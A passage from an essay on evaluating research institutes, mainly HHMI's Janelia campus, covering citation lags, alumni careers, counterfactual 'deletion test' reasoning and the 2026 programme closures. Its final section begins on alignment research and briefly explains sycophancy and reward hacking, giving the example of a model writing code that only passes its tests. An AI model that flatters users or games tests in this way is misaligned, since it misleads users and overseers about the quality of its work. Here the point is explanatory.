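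Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because papers range continuously from ordinary to extreme. Studies that set a threshold make them look very rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, of which 52, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance at about one in 1,000 for papers with few or no early citations. Glänzel and Garfield's estimate was 1.3 in every 10,000 papers, according to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*.

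These findings are compatible because delayed recognition comes in every degree and dramatic cases are rare. Even if all of Janelia's first 1,050 publications had gone almost unnoticed for five years, a one-in-1,000 chance would produce about one awakening, so the possibility of late recognition is a poor reason for a donor to delay judging a whole campus.

### When to judge

A better reason to wait is that unusual work seems to take longer to catch on. According to *SC4ANM* (2025), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in 2017 that highly novel papers, identified by first-time combinations of cited journals, are often recognized late and appear in less prestigious journals. Donors set up campuses like Janelia partly to produce such work, and an early review would undervalue it most. Benefits can also grow with time. An early evaluation of the repository Furman and Stern studied would have found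 less than a third of the eventual gain in citations.

In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea expected to wait a decade, and thought that even then it would be hard to compare Janelia's tools with the work of ordinary academic laboratories. HHMI had to make its own decisions before 2029. Under the plan in their article, Janelia would choose new research areas around 2020 and 2025, and younger group leaders who failed their ten-year review would leave with about $1.5 million of transitional funding. Two programmes also closed in 2026, three years before the decade was up.

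Rubin and O'Shea's fixed terms partly avoid the need to judge whether a research area succeeded, because they think Janelia should leave an area both when it fails and when it succeeds well enough for other funders to take it up. But HHMI still has to choose what to start next, and knowing whether its last choice was good would help.

Running Janelia for ten more years before judging it would cost $1.3 billion, at $130 million a year. By the time of the verdict, many of the scientists would have left and the campus would have changed its subject. Users' memories also fade. A biologist who picked a Janelia dye last year can say what she would have used without it, but in 2036 she may not remember that she had a choice.

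Early evidence is also much better at identifying failures than successes. If nobody outside the institute can install a program in its third year, that is important evidence that it is failing. But a thousand users that year are little evidence that it will last until year 15, since a better program may replace it in year 6. Roughly the same is true of papers, because neglected ones rarely attract attention later and popular ones nearly always lose it. A donor can therefore reasonably stop supporting a neglected tool at five years, after checking that it isn't being used unnoticed inside another tool, but should be slower to call a popular one a lasting success. New ideas deserve more patience than tools, because a lack of early interest may only mean that other scientists haven't caught up.

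HHMI could also test how far to trust its early judgements. At each five-year review, the reviewers could list the tools and ideas they expect people to be using in ten years, with a probability for each, and someone could check the list ten years later. This would cost almost nothing. If about 80 per cent of the tools they rated at 80 per cent were still in use, later reviewers would have good grounds for deciding at year five.

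## The later careers of people who worked there

A forecast of which tools will last leaves out the people who made them, many of whom will do most of their life's work somewhere else. Janelia does not offer tenure, and Rubin and O'Shea expected nearly all of its scientists to eventually take jobs elsewhere and use what they had learned to "transform their future host institutions".

People take skills and working habits with them when they leave. Gwyneth Card spent 12 years at Janelia studying how flies choose their escape movements. When she moved to Columbia University in 2022, she planned to set up a shared facility for fly research, starting with a robot to help look after 10,000 fly lines from Janelia (Janelia, 2022). Biologists at Columbia who have never visited Janelia could learn some of its methods at the facility, but records of fly orders would show almost none of this.

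Evaluators usually follow leavers with one or more of five measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First job after leaving | Whether employers want people from the campus | People who give up research a few years later |
| Independent position | Who goes on to lead a research group | Staff scientists, engineers and programmers who never wanted to lead one |
| Prizes and honours | Exceptional success | Almost everybody else |
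| Later papers and grants | Continued academic research | Work inside companies, and tools without papers |
| Trainees' success | Whether skills reach the next generation | Whether the trainees were better to begin with |

Counting only group leaders would ignore most of the people who make Janelia's tools. In 2019 scientific staff made up 40 per cent of the 190 people in its laboratories and nearly everyone in its project teams and shared facilities. Three-quarters of the researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders. If an optical engineer left to design microscopes for a manufacturer, thousands of biologists might benefit, but this count would treat the engineer as a failure.

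Prizes have a different problem because past winners often choose the next ones. In the study of HHMI investigators, the scientists whom HHMI supports at universities, about a third became members of the US National Academy of Sciences, against 4 per cent of the comparison group. But members elect new members, and many members are HHMI investigators, so Azoulay and colleagues chose not to emphasise the result.

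### Where Janelia's leavers go

There seems to be no complete public record of the people who have left Janelia. The share of its former postdoctoral researchers who now lead a group would depend on whom Janelia counted. Suppose 300 had left and Janelia could trace 200 of them, including 80 group leaders. Those 80 would be 40 per cent of those traced but only 27 per cent of those who left. Those who have given up research are probably the hardest to trace.

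Some laboratories list their former members, who have gone on to a wide range of jobs. Janelia's *Reiser Lab* page includes an assistant professor in Toronto and two former postdocs who stayed at Janelia, one as an electromechanical engineer and the other as an annotation specialist. Another Janelia laboratory lists several group leaders and professors, as well as a programme manager at the German Research Foundation, but gives no current job for one former research specialist. A Janelia careers page features two alumni, both assistant professors, beside a reminder that such posts are scarce.

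Two former group leaders, Card and Tzumin Lee, became HHMI investigators when they left in 2022. Evaluators often treat that title as a sign of elite standing, but here it is weaker evidence than an outside prize because the donor that awarded it had also employed them.

HHMI could publish a much better record at little cost, with one row for each person who has left, including technicians. Each row would list the person's job one, five and ten years later, or "unknown" if nobody could find out. People who left Flatiron would need a separate count. Its programmers can probably move to technology or finance companies more easily than fly geneticists can, so the share who become professors would be an even worse guide there.

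### Better training or better students

A campus may have successful alumni simply because it hires people who would have succeeded anywhere. According to Rubin and O'Shea, many of Janelia's recruits gave up university tenure to come. Most of those recruits would probably have had good careers without Janelia.

Counts of successful trainees have the same problem. Azoulay and colleagues counted how many people from each laboratory later won one of five prestigious early-career prizes. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 winners, or 1.13 each. The 393 comparison scientists, who had all won one of these prizes themselves, trained 90, or 0.23 each. The gap is nearly fivefold, but they chose not to emphasize it because better students may choose HHMI laboratories.

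A rough calculation shows how much sorting would explain the whole gap. Suppose each laboratory trains 20 people, and exceptional students have a 12 per cent chance of a prize wherever they train, while the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance. If nine of the 20 were exceptional in an HHMI laboratory and one in a comparison laboratory, the averages would be 1.1 and 0.2 winners. These are close to the real figures, even though both laboratories in the example train people equally well.

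Sorting that lopsided seems unlikely, but the study counted winners per investigator, not per student, and HHMI laboratories had more money and may have trained more people. If an HHMI laboratory trained 40 people, only eight of them would have to be exceptional. The prize figures are therefore compatible with anything from a large training effect to none.

### The "Yellow Berets"

One way to separate the effect of training from that of selection is to follow the people who nearly got in. The HHMI study had no information on the runners-up, so this wasn't possible there. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) follows the runners-up for a different programme.

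From 1953 the NIH brought recent medical graduates to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research under its scientists for two or three years. The posts counted as military service, so competition for them became fierce during the Vietnam War, and they attracted many doctors who might otherwise never have considered research. Historians thought the index cards on unsuccessful applicants had been lost until an NIH archivist found boxes of them in 2015.

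The study covers 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975 and follows their careers up to 2017. Of these, 1,929 joined the programme and 1,146 did not. An earlier study by Khot and colleagues compared trainees with a random sample of medical school faculty who graduated in the same years, and found that the trainees were three times as likely to become deans. But everyone in that sample was already an academic, so the study couldn't show whether the programme turned doctors into researchers. The index cards provided a better comparison group, because everyone in it had wanted a place and passed the first round of selection.

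The men who joined were still more likely than the other applicants to have a PhD, publications or a degree from a leading medical school. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of joining from his record at the time, and gave more weight to those whose outcome was unlikely. For example, a man with an 80 per cent chance of joining who didn't join counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 people, while one with a 20 per cent chance who didn't join counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After this weighting, the two groups have about the same mix of records. A similar adjustment allows for people who left research early.

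| Outcome | Joined | Did not join | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
| Papers over the career, average | 77.8 | 37.3 | 68% more (papers after training only) |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds 1.77 times as high |
| Trainees who later won a major NIH grant, average | 0.76 | 0.21 | About 68% more |

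"Research elite" here means winners of a Nobel Prize, members of the national academies, HHMI investigators, and holders of a special long-term NIH award. Participants' odds of choosing research posts doubled, but their probability of doing so was about one and a half times as high, even before weighting, so the study's summary is wrong to describe them as twice as likely to choose these posts.

The last row is the closest parallel to the HHMI prize figures. The adjustments reduce the gap from more than threefold to about 68 per cent. Even the remaining gap may partly reflect able students choosing well-known mentors, as they may have done at HHMI's laboratories.

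The weighting can correct only for what the records contain. The interviewers may have spotted promise that wasn't on paper, though there are some reasons to doubt that they did so often. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, the programme's effect on later papers was at least as large as in the whole group. When the state made a Houston medical school admit 50 applicants it had rejected after interviews, they did about as well as the other students, though in medical training rather than research.

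The men who joined also did more basic laboratory science, which made up 20 per cent of their later papers against 10 per cent for the others, and more work that connected the laboratory to disease. Interviewers could hardly have selected them for a style of research that most had never tried. This is some of the best evidence that people take working habits, and not only talent, with them when they leave an institution.

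Men who stayed two years published 49 per cent more than those who never joined, and men who stayed three years or more published 106 per cent more. The difference may be due to the extra training or to supervisors keeping the most promising people.

Janelia's effects are unlikely to be this large, because much of the NIH programme's effect came from persuading doctors to take up research, and Janelia's recruits are already researchers. The programme's effect on papers was also smaller among later applicants, perhaps because good research training had become available elsewhere. The share of NIH trainees in research posts fell from 69 per cent in their first job to 52 per cent in their last.

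HHMI could copy the design by comparing the later careers of Janelia's group leaders with those of people it interviewed for the same posts but didn't hire. It would need the old shortlists and a few weeks to search for public CVs. Janelia had only about 40 laboratories in 2019, so the groups would be small and the comparison could detect only a large effect.

### Leaving before the papers are written

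A leaver's career can be hard to interpret, as the 2026 closures at Janelia show. Six to eight rodent laboratories must wind down, and Janelia plans to give each of their leaders $1 million to help with the move. One group leader, who spoke to McMurray anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that four or five years were enough to set up the experiments but not to produce "legible papers". The group leader worried about having few papers when competing for jobs, and no outside early-career grants, because Janelia's rules forbid them.

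The evidence on HHMI investigators supports the complaint. For three years after their appointment, their output was about the same as the comparison group's, and it was higher only after four or five years. Those scientists already had working laboratories when HHMI appointed them, so someone setting up a new one would probably need longer. The three years' notice will help, but the group leaders will spend part of it looking for work and closing their laboratories.

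If an investigator from one of Janelia's two closing programmes never gets another laboratory, a hiring committee that sees a short list of papers may blame the scientist. An evaluator who counts alumni in faculty posts would blame the campus for choosing or training the person badly. Both would probably be wrong. Rubin called the investigators in the two programmes "first-rate", and Janelia is closing the programmes because their work could have gone on elsewhere. HHMI should include the damage to the scientist's career when it assesses the harm done by its change of direction.

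A good next job would also be hard to interpret, because a university has a reason to hire someone who arrives with $1 million. Rubin and O'Shea describe this kind of funding as a way to make people who leave attractive to employers. The first job therefore partly reflects the money, and a better test would be whether the person still has a laboratory five years after the funding runs out.

An evaluator should at least separate the people who finished their terms from those whose programmes closed before their terms ended. If 10 of 12 people in the first group and 3 of 8 in the second went on to lead laboratories, the overall figure would be a respectable 65 per cent, even though most people in the second group no longer led laboratories.

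Rubin and O'Shea present the HHMI investigator programme as a way to judge scientists separately from their subject. Successful group leaders can transfer to the programme, so HHMI can go on supporting the best people in a field after Janelia leaves it. But under the rule Janelia described in 2022, group leaders can apply only after completing a ten-year term. Someone who arrived in 2021 and left in 2029 would be two years short, however good their work, unless HHMI made an exception.

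## What would have happened without the campus

Even if HHMI counted the papers of everyone who had left Janelia, it wouldn't know what Janelia had added, because the same people might have written similar papers at universities. Janelia's leaders use the deletion test to address this problem. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea were confident that Janelia passed, because it had done work that nobody would have done elsewhere in the same time frame. Their evidence was that many of its main achievements were in areas where HHMI's university investigators don't generally work, such as testing new tools until other laboratories can rely on them. That shows how Janelia differed from the rest of HHMI, but a company or a university group outside HHMI might have made the same tools.

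Passing the test doesn't make the work valuable, either. If Janelia's scientists had spent ten years cataloguing the pebbles on their stretch of the Potomac, the work would have passed, because nobody else would have done it.

### Three versions of the question

Suppose a campus makes 20 widely used tools in ten years. The number that would not exist without it depends on what its scientists would have done instead and how its money would have been spent.

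| If the donor had not built the campus | Tools the world would have anyway | Difference the campus made |
|---|---|---|
| Its scientists do no research at all | 8, all made by other groups | 12 tools |
| Its scientists work at universities | 13 | 7 tools |
| Its scientists work at universities, and the donor spends the money on other researchers | 16, plus some discoveries | 4 tools, minus those discoveries |

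The deletion test is about whether Janelia's work would have happened elsewhere, so a fair answer has to include what its own people would have done in other jobs. Many of its scientists gave up tenure to go there and would otherwise probably be running laboratories somewhere else.

Those people would also have competed for grants. Azoulay and colleagues studied HHMI's university investigators and estimated that an HHMI appointment reduced a scientist's NIH funding by about 35 per cent, mostly because HHMI's scientists applied less often. This left more NIH money for other applicants. The effect should be stronger at Janelia, where scientists can't take NIH grants at all. If Janelia closed and its group leaders went back to universities, some of them would win grants that now go to other people, whose work would be lost. An evaluator who counts only Janelia's own tools leaves out this benefit.

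A donor deciding whether to build a campus needs to compare it with other uses of the money. According to Rubin and O'Shea, in 2001 HHMI was considering the alternative of raising its number of investigators by 20 per cent, from 300 to 360. It chose Janelia because it wanted more than one approach to making scientific advances. That is a reasonable motive, but it isn't evidence that Janelia did more good than 60 more investigators would have.

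The figure of 60 investigators may be too low. Janelia's budget of $130 million a year would pay for 60 investigators at nearly $2.2 million each. Nintil, a blog about how to fund science, puts an investigator's support at about $1 million a year, at which the same budget would pay for 130. The $500 million that HHMI spent on the building would have paid for another 25 over 20 years. HHMI probably spends more than Nintil's figure per investigator, since it also buys some expensive equipment, but the fair alternative to the campus may have been closer to 100 investigators than to 60.

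### How much sooner the tool arrived

Most useful tools would eventually have been developed anyway, so the deletion test usually measures how much sooner the campus made them available. Suppose 400 laboratories a year use a campus's tool for 15 years, a total of 6,000 laboratory-years. Suppose also that without the campus, a university group would have released an equally good tool three years later. The same laboratories would then have used that tool for the remaining 12 years, or 4,800 laboratory-years. The campus therefore added 1,200 laboratory-years, a fifth of what it could claim by counting all use of its tool.

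The answer is very sensitive to what one assumes about the rival.

| The rival tool | Laboratory-years without the campus | Difference the campus made |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, one year later | 5,600 | 400 |
| Equally good, three years later | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Harder to use, so only 300 laboratories adopt it, three years later | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Better, so 500 laboratories adopt it, three years later | 6,000 | 0 |
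| Never appears | 0 | 6,000 |

In the case of the better rival, the campus's early tool would have satisfied people just enough to stop anybody making the better one.

An evaluator who can't tell which row is right can give each a probability. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an equal tool would have come one year later, a 30 per cent chance that it would have come three years later and a 20 per cent chance that it would never have come, the expected difference is 200 + 360 + 1,200, or 1,760 laboratory-years. About two-thirds of that comes from the 20 per cent chance that nobody else would have made the tool. Evaluators should therefore put most of their effort into finding out whether anybody else would have made it, and much less into whether the delay would have been two years or three.

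How fast a tool spreads also matters. Suppose that 100 laboratories use the campus's tool in its first year, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 a year after that, for a total of 5,400 laboratory-years. If the rival had spread just as slowly from its later start, its use would have totaled 4,200 laboratory-years, and the difference would still be 1,200. But the campus's tool may have spread slowly because few laboratories needed such a tool yet. In that case, all 400 might have adopted the rival as soon as it came out, and the difference would fall to 600.

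These sums stop at year 15, but some effects last longer. For example, a three-year delay to one version of GCaMP might have delayed all later versions.

Counting only the use that a campus added raises the cost per result. If a tool cost $12 million to develop and was used for 6,000 laboratory-years, the campus paid $2,000 for each laboratory-year of use. If only 1,200 of those laboratory-years would not have happened without the campus, it paid $10,000 for each one it added. An annual report would probably give the lower figure.

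The hardest part is estimating how much later a tool would have appeared without the campus, because teams often drop a project when somebody else finishes first. The absence of a rival tool today is therefore weak evidence that nobody else would have built one. The best sources are the people who were working on the same problem when the campus published. An evaluator could ask them how far they had got and check their answers against their grant applications from the time, which they wrote before they knew who would finish first.

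### HHMI's investigators at universities

Azoulay and colleagues came closest to measuring what HHMI's money adds when they compared HHMI's university investigators with scientists who relied on ordinary NIH grants. HHMI typically appointed people for five years, let them change direction whenever they liked, and asked to see only their five best papers at review. If it dropped them, it paid for two more years. A typical NIH grant in the study lasted three years and paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, and the money stopped if the NIH didn't renew it.

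HHMI was also lenient at first. It ended about 15 per cent of appointments after the first term and 28 per cent of the rest after the second. A scientist's record since the last review had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second.

HHMI appointed the 73 investigators in the study between 1993 and 1995. Similar juries had chosen the 393 prizewinners in the comparison group at a slightly earlier stage in their careers. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists already had an average of 8.5 papers in the most cited 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prizewinners. A simple comparison of the two groups' later work would therefore have attributed some of this existing advantage to HHMI.

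To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier papers, NIH funding, sex, degree, career stage and type of laboratory. They left out four HHMI scientists whose records no prizewinner could match and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of appointment, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners. They then weighted the prizewinners, much as in the later study of the NIH's trainee doctors. Each prizewinner's weight was p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance of appointment, so a prizewinner with a 50 per cent chance counts as one person and one with a 20 per cent chance counts as a quarter of a person.

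Their preferred method compares changes, as Furman and Stern's did. They measured how much each scientist's output grew between 1986–94 and 1998–2006, then subtracted the weighted prizewinners' growth from the HHMI scientists' growth. This cancels out any lasting difference between two people, such as one being cleverer or more hard-working, because it is present in both periods.

The table gives the increase in output that each method attributes to HHMI.

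| Papers | Comparing the groups after appointment | Comparing growth, without weights | Comparing growth, with weights (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most cited 25% | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Most cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

The bottom right figure is the famous one, which Azoulay and colleagues give as 96 per cent in their summary. Its standard error implies a wide range, from about 23 to 215 per cent, because very few papers reach the top 1 per cent and there were only 69 HHMI scientists.

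Azoulay and colleagues also found that HHMI scientists had about 35 per cent more flops than the comparison group. They defined a flop as a paper that ranked lower, for its year, than anything the scientist had published before appointment. For example, the biologist Iva Greenwald's lowest-ranked paper before her appointment was at the 52nd percentile. After HHMI appointed her, she published three flops, at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles, and three papers in the top 1 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues think the extra flops are hard to reconcile with the idea that HHMI simply picks stars and takes the credit, because stars should not start failing more often.

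The argument is weaker than it seems, because scientists who publish more papers will also publish more bad ones. In a weighted comparison of the groups after appointment, HHMI scientists had roughly 25 per cent more papers and between 31 and 37 per cent more flops. Their rate of flops per paper was therefore only slightly higher, if at all.

The evidence that the scientists changed direction is stronger. The subject keywords on their papers before and after appointment overlapped about 10 per cent less than the prizewinners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. NIH reviewers also gave worse scores to grant applications from HHMI scientists. The reviewers may have disliked adventurous proposals, or scientists with HHMI money may have taken less trouble over their applications.

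### Did HHMI cause it, or pick well?

Nintil objects that HHMI's judges had information that wasn't in the data. They read the candidates' papers and plans closely, and a good judge might spot a scientist who was about to do something original. The statistical model of who got appointed explained only about 16 per cent of the variation, by a rough measure, so it left out most of what the judges relied on.

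Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers. If you pick mediocre managers whose recent results match those of the best, many of them will have been lucky, and their results will get worse. Similarly, a prizewinner whose record happened to match an HHMI scientist's may have been at a peak. The weighted prizewinners' output of highly cited papers fell after the appointment date, which fits this explanation, and Nintil notes that the study doesn't account for the fall.

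Nintil therefore puts more trust in the unweighted comparison of growth, which gives 43 per cent (44 with normal rounding) instead of 96. It says that Azoulay and colleagues admit their preferred method is more prone to bias from existing trends, but they argue that the unweighted comparison is. HHMI tended to appoint people just after a few exceptionally good years, and some of them would have fallen back to their usual level anyway. An unweighted comparison would attribute that decline to HHMI and so understate its effect.

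Azoulay and colleagues think the HHMI scientists had been lucky and were likely to do less well later, while Nintil thinks this of the prizewinners. Both are probably right to some extent, so the true effect may well lie between 44 and 97 per cent, though the data don't rule out a smaller one.

Azoulay and colleagues have other defences. Universities nominated candidates for HHMI at the time, and each had only a few places, so adventurous scientists couldn't put themselves forward. Nintil replies that a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate those same scientists. The two groups were also well matched beforehand in the novelty of their topics. Azoulay and two other colleagues separately studied whether scientists get more citations just for having the HHMI title, and found only a very modest effect.

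HHMI could learn much of what would have happened without the campus by keeping its list of runners-up. It gave nominees letter grades rather than fine scores, so a researcher couldn't have compared people just above and below a cut-off. But HHMI could fill the last few places in each round by drawing lots among candidates its judges rated equally. After ten years, those who lost the draw would be a fair comparison group, and the judges would have given up very little, since they had rated those candidates the same.

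The study of HHMI investigators is evidence about giving excellent scientists long, flexible funding, which Janelia also does, but it can't show whether putting them all in one place helps. HHMI's investigators stay at their universities, lead groups of 10 to 25 people, and can apply for other grants. Janelia's group leaders have small groups and no outside grants, and they share a building with many engineers.

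The 39 per cent estimate is more useful as evidence about the alternative HHMI turned down in 2001, which was to fund more investigators. The 73 investigators published an average of 29 papers each in their first five years. If the estimate is right, about eight of each investigator's papers would not have existed without HHMI. Sixty more investigators would then have added roughly 980 papers in ten years. Janelia published 1,050 in its first ten, but many of those would have appeared anyway, written by the same people at universities. On papers alone, funding investigators looks like the better use of the money.

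That calculation favours the investigators, since the effect took four or five years to show, and the next 60 scientists on HHMI's list would probably have been a little weaker than the first 300. It also leaves out the tools, which were Janelia's purpose. Still, the better HHMI's investigator programme is, the higher the standard Janelia has to meet. Azoulay and colleagues point out that HHMI's scientists do not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so part of the effect may come from having more money.

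### The NIH's own version

In 2004 the NIH began its own long, flexible funding for a few scientists, the Director's Pioneer Award, worth about $700,000 a year for five years. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director’s Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the research funded by the 2004 to 2006 awards had unusually high impact and whether its methods were highly innovative.

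The Pioneer study had better comparison groups than the HHMI study. It compared the 35 Pioneers with finalists who missed the award, ordinary NIH grantees with similar records, HHMI investigators, and ordinary grants drawn at random. It also used expert ratings as well as citations. According to Nintil, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers, up to five from each scientist, for impact and innovation.

The Pioneers and the HHMI investigators ranked about equally at the top, followed by the finalists, the matched grantees and the random grants. The experts' ratings separated the groups clearly. A paper in the top quarter of the matched grantees' work was rated about the same as one in the bottom quarter of the Pioneers'. The experts rated HHMI's investigators higher than the Pioneers for using difficult or unproven equipment and techniques, the kind of work Janelia does.

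The finalists should be the fairest comparison because they nearly won, but they had slightly weaker citation records before the award. The NIH also wanted to fund research that nobody else would, so its reviewers marked down some excellent proposals because the scientist could get the money elsewhere. In effect, the NIH applied the deletion test when it chose the winners. The finalists may therefore have been just as able as the winners but have proposed safer work, in which case some of the difference in impact would not be due to the award.

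An earlier NIH evaluation, which Nintil describes, followed up unsuccessful applicants and found that 80 per cent had gone ahead with their idea at least in part, and 24 per cent had done all of it. They used other grants or worked without funding. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies about what happens when a donor rejects a proposal. It suggests that applicants dropped about one idea in five and pursued more than half in a reduced form.

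Those figures probably overstate how much of the winners' work would have survived, because the reviewers tried to pick projects that were least likely to happen without the award. People may also be reluctant to admit that they gave up on an idea. But HHMI could do the same for Janelia by asking unsuccessful applicants for group leader jobs what became of the research they had proposed.

The Pioneers published more than the matched grantees, but not more per dollar. An ordinary NIH grant cost a little less than half as much as a Pioneer award. On Nintil's reading of the evaluation's charts, spending the same money on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations. By a rough calculation, 35 awards at $3.5 million each cost about $120 million and led to fewer than 300 papers, or more than $400,000 a paper.

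Adding up citations favours whoever publishes the most papers, and the award existed to produce a few exceptional ones. The Pioneers' most cited papers got more citations than those from the random grants, but Nintil found no per-dollar figure for this, which is what a donor would most want. Lal and colleagues concluded that the programme had worked. Nintil thinks the results are compatible with that but can't prove it, because the awards weren't assigned at random.

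### Rare successes

A campus might produce ordinary work for 20 years, then make one discovery that justifies its entire cost. If so, comparing averages will nearly always give the wrong answer.

In an invented example, each of a campus's 40 laboratories has a 2 per cent chance of a major breakthrough in a decade, and each of 40 similar university laboratories has a 1 per cent chance. Although the campus is twice as good, there is a 45 per cent chance that it has no breakthrough in that time. It will finish the decade ahead of the universities only about 42 per cent of the time and behind them 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise they will be level, usually because neither has had a breakthrough.

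The HHMI data show how much can depend on one person. The 73 investigators had an average of 10,550 career citations, but the median was 6,672, and one scientist had 117,401, about 15 per cent of the group's total. Nintil calculates from the same data that HHMI investigators were more than four times as likely as the prizewinners to win a Nobel Prize. But each group had only one Nobel winner, so the ratio comes entirely from the groups' different sizes, and it would have been zero if HHMI's winner had missed out.

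There is some evidence that funding like HHMI's helps most with rare successes. The effect Azoulay and colleagues found was more than twice as large for papers in the top 1 per cent as for papers in general. They give the example of Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all the money on the third, which worked within four years and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

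People usually tell Capecchi's story as a criticism of the NIH, but the NIH did pay for the work, which he pursued against its advice. He shared the Nobel Prize with Oliver Smithies and Martin Evans, so others might well have developed some of the technique without him, only later. Even for Nobel-winning work, an evaluation has to estimate how long the discovery would otherwise have been delayed.

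Any campus can use the argument from rare successes, whatever it has produced. If Janelia had produced nothing of note by 2036, its leaders could say that the great discovery would come in 2040, and nobody could prove them wrong. A donor who accepts the argument should therefore write down at the start what kind of success would justify the campus, and by when. O'Shea has come close to doing this for the fish project. She told NPR, the US public radio network, that she would be "ecstatic" if in ten years scientists understood one complex behaviour in the fish, such as how they swim in schools.

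It is also hard to compare a whole campus with similar institutes, because there are very few of them and little formal evidence. Azoulay and Li wrote in 2020, in a passage that Nintil quotes, that they knew of no empirical evidence comparing the merits of outside grants and in-house research. The obvious group to study is the NIH's own staff of about 1,200 lead researchers, who, like Janelia's, don't have to apply for grants.

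Nintil makes a quick comparison of Nobel Prizes. It counts six winners among the NIH's in-house researchers, or about five per 1,000 current researchers, and 32 among HHMI's scientists, or 128 per 1,000. Nintil warns that these rates divide prizes won over many decades by today's staff numbers. The selection effect is also severe here, because HHMI looks for people who have already made a major discovery, so the comparison reflects hiring more than the effect of the institutes.

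### The programmes that failed

Janelia's leaders have applied the deletion test to their own programmes. The two they decided to close in June 2026 were Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, which studied how the brain produces thought and started in 2019, and 4D Cellular Physiology, which started in 2022. Rubin told McMurray that the investigators in both were first-rate but that the programmes failed the metric of "if they weren't doing it at Janelia, it wouldn't happen". He called the change a "major course correction" and said Janelia's mission was to do things universities couldn't.

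This argument is strong on its own terms. If a first-rate programme would do equally well at a university, having it at Janelia makes almost no difference, however many good papers it publishes. A donor who kept it for its quality would be paying for work that would have been done anyway.

The decision is harder to reconcile with the 15-year terms that Rubin and O'Shea had proposed seven years earlier. They wanted fixed terms because they distrusted real-time judgements about when to leave a field, but the closures relied on such judgements, made after seven years in one case and four in the other. Perhaps universities caught up faster than Janelia's leaders expected, or perhaps the programmes never passed the test. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience grew out of Janelia's existing brain research, and how the brain produces thought is not a neglected question.

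The anonymous group leader who worried about having too few papers worked in that programme, and also told McMurray that Janelia had broken "all promises of long-term stability". A scientist in the other programme no longer trusted HHMI, since it could change its mind at any moment. These complaints about fairness also bear on the research. Azoulay and colleagues set out to test a theory, developed by one of them, Gustavo Manso, that a funder gets more adventurous work if it can commit to not stopping people early, even when stopping them would by then be efficient. Janelia's next recruits will know that a 15-year programme can close after four. Some may choose projects that they could finish in that time or that would look good to a university, which are the projects most likely to fail the deletion test.

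Outside scientists disagreed about the replacement. Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, criticised spending so much on a "niche topic of uncertain value" when research money is so short. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia, thought Janelia had probably chosen the right animal for finding out how a whole nervous system produces behaviour. *Danionella* may pass the deletion test because the idea is too ambitious for anybody else, or because most neuroscientists don't think it's worth the money, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

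The fish may not pass the test either. Laboratories at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, already work on it, and NPR reports that it has been appearing in more laboratories in recent years. Those laboratories probably couldn't build the microscopes, the complete map of the brain's connections and the thousands of tanks that Janelia plans. If so, the tools pass the test, but some of the experiments that Janelia's own scientists do with them may not. The old programmes might have looked better if Janelia's leaders had separated the tools from the experiments in the same way.

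Almost everyone who knows enough to apply the test has a stake in the answer. Janelia's leaders were choosing between the old programmes and a project of their own. The group leaders stood to lose their laboratories. University scientists in the same field have a reason to say they could have done the work. Two of the outsiders who welcomed the fish project already study the fish and will benefit from the tools. People in distant fields are impartial, but they don't know the field well enough to tell what would have happened.

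HHMI has a partial solution in its investigator programme, which uses panels of eminent people from outside HHMI to review scientists. A similar panel could apply the test to Janelia, although some members might hope for HHMI money later. Hiding which project is which would help. HHMI could write anonymous one-page descriptions of the old programmes and the new one, and ask 30 university scientists whether they or anybody they know would do the work in the next five years, and who would pay for it.

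What happens to the rodent laboratories that must leave will also provide an answer. If Rubin is right, most of them will be doing much the same research at universities by 2031. If they have dropped it because no funder would support it, the programmes passed the test and Janelia was wrong to close them. Each leader takes $1 million along, which will make it easier to continue, so a laboratory that still gives up would be especially strong evidence against the decision. HHMI would need to ask each group leader about their plans now, because in five years some will have forgotten them and others will say that they always meant to change subject.

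## What counts as progress in alignment research

Neuroscientists disagree about whether Janelia's fish project is worth its cost, but most would recognise a complete wiring map of the fish's brain as an achievement. Alignment research has no equivalent milestone, and experts can read the same result and disagree about whether it is progress, or even whether it made the world safer.

### What alignment researchers work on

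Most work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend is now about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

The further training doesn't always teach what the developers intended. If people prefer answers that flatter them, a model may learn to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests may learn to write code that does nothing but pass them. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the job.

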